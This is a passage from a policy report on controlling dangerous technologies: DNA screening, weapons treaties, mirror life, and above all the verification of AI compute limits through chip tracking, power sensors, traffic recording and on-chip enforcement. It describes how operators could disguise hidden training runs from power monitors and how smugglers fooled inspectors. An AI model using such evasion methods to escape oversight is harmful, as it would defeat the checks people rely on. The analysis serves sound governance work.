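| EU Biotech Act | Every business making or selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |

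The American policy is much stricter than the one it replaces. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers itself. A recipient of federal funding who breaks the rules can lose it for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

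But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A later president can change it, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide. The Senate bill would close the gap in coverage and, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, add audits and adversarial testing. In June, the chief executives of several leading AI companies and of DNA manufacturers signed a letter supporting mandatory screening, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in January 2027, somebody will have to introduce it again.

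The European proposal has the widest scope of the three and includes fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. China has more suppliers of gene-length DNA than any other country but no national screening rule, though some of its largest companies belong to the consortium. Elsewhere, a careless supplier's main legal risk comes from export controls. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that companies face penalties only if regulators discover they sent dangerous material abroad without a licence.

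### Machines that print DNA on the premises

Bostrom suggested leaving DNA synthesis to a few monitored companies in response to machines like the benchtop synthesiser, which lets a laboratory make DNA without ordering it.

The new American policy allows such machines but requires each one to run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* proposes a security certificate for the machines, and says that modern cryptography would allow central screening even of machines with no network connection. Such screening is another example of structured transparency, since it could be reliable without revealing a company's designs to the people doing the screening.

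However, the policy applies only to new machines. 王 reports that it encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but doesn't require them to. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. Their doubts deserve attention because they work for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA screening, and helped to write the IFP strategy. They warn that technical advances over the past six months, including AI agents, have forced them to change their plans, and that screening may become less robust than they had hoped.

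### A treaty without inspectors

Screening is aimed at individuals and small groups. A government can make its own DNA, so restraining governments requires a treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. It has nearly 190 members and a support staff of about four people, but no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and secretly expanded its weapons programme at about the same time. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people, did much of the work.

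In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not inspect the site, and the Soviet story was not disproved until after the Soviet Union collapsed, when researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations lay in a line downwind of the plant. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

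Inspectors with good access can recognise a large biological weapons programme. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts tried to conceal the work, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive. UN inspectors in Iraq learned that the country had imported almost 40 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But both teams had unusual advantages. Pasechnik had told the first team where to look, and the second was inspecting a country that had just lost a war.

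Diplomats spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Supporters replied that no inspection system catches everyone, and that visits would at least make cheating harder and riskier. The Iraqi and Soviet cases favour the supporters' argument for large programmes. The Americans were probably right that the protocol would not catch small ones, because a few scientists can clean a laboratory in days.

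A new working group has been discussing compliance and verification since 2023. It missed its preferred deadline at the end of 2025, and every member must agree to its proposals. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would detect activity inside a closed laboratory.

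### A treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate of several hundred people, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed them while inspectors watched. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Inspectors also regularly visit ordinary chemical plants. The chemical industry helped make these visits possible by supporting the treaty.

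Destroying a state's declared stocks doesn't show whether it has undeclared ones. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later, somebody used a Russian-developed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

The treaty provides challenge inspections for suspicions of this kind. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. This avoids the veto that Baruch worried about in 1946, and on paper it is one of the strongest powers in arms control. No member has ever used it, not even Britain after Salisbury. Governments may fear that a search will find nothing and appear to clear the suspect, or that the suspect will demand an inspection in return. The power may still deter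 some cheating, but a cheating state has little reason to expect an inspection after almost thirty years without a request.

Syria was the convention's hardest test. It joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors soon found that the declaration didn't match their samples or Syria's own records, and Syria amended it repeatedly without resolving the doubts. In April 2017 government aircraft used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than a hundred sites might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. Syria had declared fewer than thirty.

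Those 1,300 tonnes could have killed a great many people, so the inspectors achieved something important. They knew years before the regime fell that its declaration was incomplete, but they could not make a hostile government declare the rest.

### Keeping smallpox in two laboratories

Smallpox comes closer than any other biological hazard to the central ownership that the Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed for uranium. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or gave them up. Since the 1980s only two places have had permission to keep the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and a Russian institute, now the Vector centre in Siberia. WHO teams inspect both. Member states have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy the last stocks, partly so that scientists can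 keep developing drugs and vaccines.

Conditions for restricting smallpox were unusually favourable because the virus has no animal host, hardly anyone had a commercial reason to keep it, and every country had just benefited from its eradication. Even so, in July 2014 workers clearing a storage room on a government campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, at least two of which contained live virus. For three decades the laboratory had unknowingly broken the rule against keeping the virus, and no WHO inspector would have thought to look there.

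Securing stocks of a virus doesn't prevent people from making it from its genetic sequence. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. IFP estimates that the genetic material, which cost them $300,000, would now cost less than $1,000. Control over smallpox therefore depends increasingly on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Mirror life and Asilomar

Most controls arrive after the technology. In the case of mirror life, scientists are trying to agree on restrictions first.

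Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could attack it. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. They thought this would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe.

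They had no objection to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, some of which might make long-lasting drugs. The debate since then has mostly been about the steps between such molecules and a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make those drugs easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Some chemists think that restrictions this early would block useful work over a danger that is still hypothetical. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. The United States has since accepted the general principle that some research should not be done. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as writing in July that some categories of research are "too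 risky to pursue", although his example was research that makes existing pathogens more dangerous.

The usual precedent is the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where about 150 people, most of them scientists, discussed how to end the pause on recombinant DNA research. They matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment and deferred the most dangerous ones. The NIH turned their advice into guidelines the following year and later relaxed them as researchers learned that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

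It helped that the field was small and that most of it depended on public grants. The guidelines bound only institutions with NIH funding, the same limitation as the DNA policy of 2026, but few others were doing the work at the time. Mirror life also involves few laboratories, and nobody yet earns a living from mirror cells. Restrictions are therefore much easier to impose now than they would be after a company had built a factory around a mirror ribosome, just as the planners of 1946 would have struggled to take back reactors that they had classed as safe. Acting early means relying on predictions, so there needs to be a way to loosen the rules as well as tighten them.

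### What would show that control in biology is feasible

The clearest evidence would come from repeating the test of 38 suppliers, without warning, once the American policy is fully in force. If 35 or more stopped the order, they would reach IFP's 90 per cent target. The testers should also pose as private buyers, whom the policy doesn't cover. They should measure how long honest customers wait, too, because a system that stopped every test order by making ordinary research intolerably slow would not last.

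To test whether inspections can detect state programmes, members of the Biological Weapons Convention could run blind trials. Inspectors would visit a dozen working vaccine plants, and the hosts would have planted evidence of weapons work in a few of them. If the inspectors could find it without learning trade secrets or accusing innocent plants, the American objection of 2001 would be much weaker. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors already know how to search, so the evidence there would have to come from a member requesting a challenge inspection and getting one.

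Control of mirror life will face its first serious test when a laboratory has a profitable reason to cross the agreed line.

Control would look less feasible if benchtop machines spread without working locks or small groups no longer needed commercial suppliers, because screening more orders would then achieve little. Monrad and colleagues say they would give screening a lower priority in that case, even though they have championed it for years. Sentinel Bio has already started a second programme to look for other chokepoints, beginning with contract laboratories, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens.

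## Limiting spread and detecting breaches: advanced AI

A trained AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. The chips used to train it are easier to control because they are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make. Most proposals for controlling AI therefore target computing power, or "compute".

### Why chips are the chokepoint

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC relies on to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. An agency could track the chips from a few dozen factories, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

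Training a leading model also takes a great many chips at once. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which a US executive order of 2023 temporarily required companies to report. Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run would need

10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

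With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 130,000 British homes. A data centre of that size is hard to hide from satellites or from its electricity supplier.

In other respects, compute is a worse chokepoint than uranium. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that compute has far more civilian uses than fissile material or even DNA synthesis tools, so no agency could simply lock it away. China is also developing its own chips. Once a company has trained a model, it can run a copy on far fewer chips than training required.

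### What an authority would have to restrain

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists 35 measures and grades their readiness. A high grade means no technological hurdle remains, and a low one means nobody has a working prototype. The table groups some of the measures by the activity each would mainly restrain.

| Activity | Measures graded high | Measures graded medium or low |
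|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, limiting operations per run | Chips that report their own location (low) |
| Running or adapting existing models | Controls at the data centre, such as switching chips off | Monitoring through software (low), control of consumer computers (low) |
| Algorithmic progress | Tracking key researchers, instructing AI models not to help with such research | Defining and banning dangerous research (medium) |
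| Spread | Limits on open release, access for approved users only | Security for model weights (medium), models that run only on particular hardware (low) |

Post-training, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, usually takes much less compute than the original training, so counting chips is a poor way to detect it.

Tracking researchers gets a high grade because it needs no new technology. But the agency would be monitoring people rather than machines, and many scientists would find that hard to accept before an emergency.

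The grade for controls at the data centre looks generous. It covers both switching chips off, which is easy, and using external measurements to work out what they are doing, which is still experimental.

A simpler plan in the same paper is to stop making new AI chips. Rival governments could check this without entering each other's data centres, because chip factories are large, expensive and fragile. The plan depends on acting early, since it leaves existing chips running. In 2025 forecasters expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold within two years.

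### Numbers for a treaty

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations so that inspectors could monitor them. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a registered, monitored facility.

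At 40 per cent use, 16 H100s would take about five years to do 10²⁴ operations. A university could therefore keep a few chips without being able to break the main rule quickly. But the limit is strict by industry standards. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times as many operations.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Like MIRI's draft, it relies on gathering chips into monitored facilities. Seven of the eight proposals would use on-site inspections, but only four would use verification mechanisms inside the chips.

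A government needs less preparation if it restrains only its own companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think that the United States could do this today with almost none. It could order a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. Or it could require them to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results from that research. Auditors inside the companies would check these shares. This is plausible because a government can punish its own companies for lying to an auditor, which it can't do to a foreign state.

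### Layers of verification

Verifying an agreement between states is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as the operator claims and followed the rules, that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A state that defeated one layer would still have to defeat the others. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the layers might not detect smaller ones.

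| Method | What it can reveal | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export records | Where a chip was supposed to go | In use, but easy to forge |
| Site inspection | Whether the chips are there | In use, but slow and expensive |
| Response-time checks | Roughly where a chip is | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training a model | Tested on single chips and in simulations of a data centre |
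| Network taps | Whether declared work matches the data going in and out | Designed, but not built |
| Chips that enforce rules | Whether each chip kept to its limits | Concept and early research |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any kind of breach | Available, but unpredictable |

### Finding the chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chips can pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers before reaching a data centre. It rates paperwork checks as the least effective way to locate chips, because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. Site inspections are much better, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, lacks the money to make them routine.

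Smugglers can also fool inspectors who visit. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers they had already shipped. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works.

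Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, more than enough for the 10²⁶ run above. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

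A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature confirming its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, because the round trip from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

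Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, although it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They also suggest asking customers at short notice to send particular chips back. Neither method reveals what a chip is being used for.

### Measuring power

An operator can falsify the activity records that a chip's own software produces, but it has much less control over the inspectors' own sensor measuring the current in a power cable.

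Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached such a sensor to one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training from running models and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before. They then disguised training in four ways. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time without having seen them before. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule to check for a characteristic dip in power. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

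Inspectors can't anticipate every disguise, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained software to recognise only permitted work and raise an alarm at anything else. In a day of recordings, it detected all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in nearly nine hours of permitted work. But the method relies on honest reference recordings. If the operator contaminated them, the system could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would be more likely to notice if they had left out a permitted activity by mistake, because the alarm then sounded almost constantly when the chip performed it.

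Both tests involved a single chip, whereas a real inspector would more likely have a meter on a rack or a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated that case. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall in a rhythm. The paper's method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. These figures are encouraging, but nobody has yet reproduced them in a working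 data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

Measuring *how much* computing took place is much harder. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

Inspectors can measure total energy use, but the operator can change the energy used per operation, for example by using a different number format. Suppose an honest job could use from 80 to 100 units of energy. A reading of 100 could come from an honest job that used all 100 units, or from one that used 80 while hidden work used the other 20.

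Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and his co-authors calculated that power readings alone could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. They constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. Giving inspectors extra powers, such as repeating the declared work under observation, cut the worst case to 5.9 per cent.

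In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, even 5.9 per cent would allow about 5 × 10²⁵ hidden operations over 100 days, which is fifty times the limit in MIRI's draft. On present evidence, a ban on training models in certain data centres would be easier to verify by power readings than a cap on the number of operations.

### Recording the traffic

An operator who secretly trains a model in a monitored data centre still has to get the model out. In 2025, Oxford researchers led by Ben Harack proposed a "digital perimeter" that would record a data centre's traffic, and Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to do this.

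The proposed device would sit on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. It would compute hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of all the data that passes and send only the hashes to the inspectors. Inspectors could then pick hashes at random and demand the original data. A separate secure facility would check that the data matched the hash and that the declared work would have produced it. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

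This is another example of structured transparency, because the inspectors never see the data themselves. An optical splitter also lets the operator see everything the device sends to the inspectors. A major advantage of the design is that it needs no processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single technique can adequately assure a buyer that a capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip.

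By one estimate, a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it difficult to smuggle out the result of secret training, but would not directly prevent the training itself. It also depends on physical monitoring, because an unrecorded cable or someone walking out with a disk would defeat it.

### Hardware that enforces the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would go beyond detection and stop a chip from breaking an agreed limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research agency ARIA, describes the design. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitored its instructions and data. The second processor could block a training run above the agreed size, or prove to outsiders that the chip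 had complied with the rules without revealing the model. Buterin's chip that needs weekly signatures is a cruder version of the same idea.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses both building the parts into new chips and adding them to existing ones. Both would take time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) conceptual, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware off-switches and meters that count operations on the chip as being at the research stage. It finds that the mechanisms an international treaty most needs are still missing.

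Nvidia opposes hardware off-switches on principle. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported that August, calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so a hacker who took over the switch could do great harm. Nvidia compares off-switches to the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

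The company also had a commercial reason to reassure customers. Days before the statement, China's internet regulator had summoned it over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

The security argument is strong against a secret switch under one government's control. It is weaker against an open design that several parties have tested and must jointly activate. Baker and colleagues recommend such joint approval for any enforcement action. A joint switch could still have flaws, and attackers would have a strong incentive to find them. The argument doesn't apply to a location check that can't turn anything off.

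### Insiders and intelligence agencies

In the nuclear and biological cases, exiles, defectors and intelligence services found several programmes that inspectors had missed. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower schemes and staff interviews are among the layers that need the least preparation, but that how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

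If each member of a secret AI project has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of reporting it, a project with 500 members has a 92 per cent chance of being reported within a year. With 20 members, the chance is under 10 per cent. AI companies are already handing more of their research to AI systems, so secret projects may need fewer people over time, and reporting by members could become a weaker safeguard as the danger grows.

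An authoritarian state may also punish informers so severely that the 0.5 per cent figure is far too high. Other governments would then depend on their intelligence agencies, which can't always reveal how they got their information. That makes it hard to convince a third country that a breach has occurred.

### How the option decays

The 29,000 chips in the earlier example are hard to hide, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same training run would need only about 360 chips four years later (29,000 ÷ 3⁴). If it improves sixfold a year, the run would need about 22, which would fit in three ordinary AI servers.

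| Yearly improvement | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 16,000 | 9,000 | 2,800 | 12.8 |
| 3-fold | 9,700 | 3,200 | 360 | 6.8 |
| 6-fold | 4,800 | 800 | 22 | 4.2 |

The last column uses MIRI's threshold for registering a cluster. A cheat could get down to that threshold sooner by training for longer, because a 400-day run needs only a quarter as many chips as a 100-day run. A fixed limit on operations also weakens as algorithms improve. If their efficiency triples every year, 10²⁴ operations four years from now would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁵ today. To hold capabilities constant, an agency would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.

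The rates are very uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their range was five to fourteen months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gains they could explain appeared only at large scale, and that small models had improved much more slowly. If that continues, someone with a few hidden servers would benefit less than the table suggests.

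Restrictions might also slow progress, because researchers need a lot of compute to test new methods. MIRI's draft would restrict some of this research as well. But AI systems that can do research themselves might speed up progress.

The amount of compute needed for the first really dangerous system also matters. If it needs 10²⁸ operations rather than 10²⁶, a developer would need 2.9 million chips at first, and threefold yearly progress would take a little over four years to reduce that to 29,000. This would give an agency much more time, provided its registry was working before the number of chips became small.

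### Models that have already spread

Controlling chips is less useful once a dangerous model exists and others can obtain it. Open models are the easiest to obtain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In late 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. The gap varies with the test, but if a closed model turned out to be dangerous, governments might have only a few months to stop someone from publishing an equivalent.

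Another way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. This is Anthropic's own account, and it is hard to say how much the three companies' models gained. Distillation still requires chips, but probably far fewer than inventing the capability would. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, leaving them weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

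Anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing Llama with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online. Companies now guard their best models much more closely, but a 2024 RAND report listed 38 distinct ways to attack them.

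A treaty could still restrict large data centres from running a stolen model for millions of users, but it would do little about a small group that wanted only one copy.

### The law in December 2026

The United States already restricts exports of the most advanced chips, and Congress is close to tightening the rules. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 11 November 2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill included three chip measures, which the Trump administration had discussed with lawmakers but not endorsed. According to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, by 4 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include them in the final version of the bill, which had yet to pass.

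| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require a way to track exported AI chips |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

The second measure addresses a gap in the export rules. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying the chips. In mid-November the Commerce Department took its own first step against this practice. The Senate has separately passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from chip smugglers.

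An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its own tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the tool is software on the customer's servers, not a tracker or off-switch built into the chip. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia has not said what happens to customers who don't comply. Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips, so the tool still doesn't cover most of them.

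Export controls and an option to halt AI need some of the same tools, and Avellar and Grunewald expect tracking chips for export controls to provide practice for a halt. But the two can conflict. A chip registry run by Nvidia for American auditors would not satisfy Beijing, and it wouldn't cover the chips American companies keep at home. Tighter controls also give China more reason to build a separate supply chain. If it succeeds, the United States will lose some of its control over the chip supply, and any later treaty will have to count Chinese chips that no American company has tracked.

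### What would show that the United States and China could verify a deal

The most useful evidence would come from a joint trial in a working data centre with several thousand chips. One team would run permitted work and sometimes hide a training run in it, while a team of inspectors tried to detect the hidden runs with power meters and network taps. The hiding team should be free to adapt to the detectors, which the operators in Kimpson's experiments did not do. If the inspectors caught 30 out of 30 hidden runs, they could be about 95 per cent confident that they would miss no more than one in ten. They would also have to record false alarms, because a system that repeatedly accused an honest government would soon lose support.

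The two countries would also need to show that they can count chips accurately enough. Suppose a country has computing power equal to 10 million H100s. An error of 1 per cent would leave 100,000 unaccounted for, enough for three of the 10²⁶ runs at once. To rule out even one such run, the count would have to be accurate to about 0.3 per cent. Measurement error causes the same problem in a large plutonium plant, but with chips the problem will get worse as each training run needs fewer of them. Both governments could start by exchanging factory production figures and checking them against their own intelligence.

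Each side would also have to trust the measuring equipment. Either side could build many identical devices, let the other choose some at random to take apart, and then seal and install the rest.

None of this requires either country to agree to a pause first. Refusing even a small trial would be a bad sign for a treaty, but it wouldn't prove that verification is technically impossible. Better evidence of impossibility would be a team that repeatedly hid large training runs from every layer of verification at once, or a developer who matched a leading model with a few hundred chips.

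## Are reserve powers and surveillance systems misused?

Uranium, synthetic DNA and AI chips differ in how easily an authority can monitor them, but in each case somebody has to hold the power to step in. This standby capacity can do harm in four ways. The holder may use it for purposes nobody agreed to, a successor with different aims may take it over, an outsider may break into it, and people may change what they read or say just because they know it exists. A safeguard against one may be useless against another. Strict judicial oversight won't keep out a hacker, for example, and strong encryption doesn't help if a new government inherits the keys.

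### Emergencies that don't end

In 1973 President Nixon threatened to pay for military operations in Cambodia under a forgotten Civil War law, and the US Senate searched for every emergency power Congress had granted. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, the search found more than 470. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) notes that the country had also been in a state of emergency for over forty years.

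Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president has to announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end the emergency, and originally could end it by a simple majority in each house. These limits have mostly failed. Presidents routinely renew old emergencies, and Congress has almost never held the six-monthly votes. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without giving the president a chance to veto the cancellation. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress did not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

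As a result, 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going if the president wants it to continue. Under Ackerman's proposal, which requires a larger majority each time an emergency is renewed, 21 of 100 legislators could end one at the final stage.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies that US presidents had declared by June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that more than half were still in effect. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, puts the number in effect at 54, up from 30 in 2013.

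Emergencies that rely on the 1977 sanctions law often last nearly a decade, according to Casey and colleagues. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iran was holding American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents still renew the emergency every year. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* describes the renewal of another emergency in September 2026. The Brennan Center list suggests that few people check the paperwork. An emergency about Iranian oil lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and one from 1980 seems never to have been renewed or ended.

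A long-running emergency isn't always a misuse of power, however. Most of these emergencies support sanctions, which Congress has often told presidents to impose. Some cover dangerous technology, including one from 1994 on weapons of mass destruction. After the main export-control statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force under an emergency until Congress passed a new law in 2018. The emergency stood in for legislation that most politicians wanted but hadn't yet passed.

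The range of powers that an emergency declaration unlocks is more worrying. The Brennan Center has identified 137 statutory powers that may become available when a US president declares an emergency, and 13 more when Congress does. They include powers to ban farm exports and waive rules on dumping garbage at sea. The National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency, and Diamond (2026) writes in *One Emergency After Another* that nearly a hundred provisions have no meaningful condition apart from the declaration itself.

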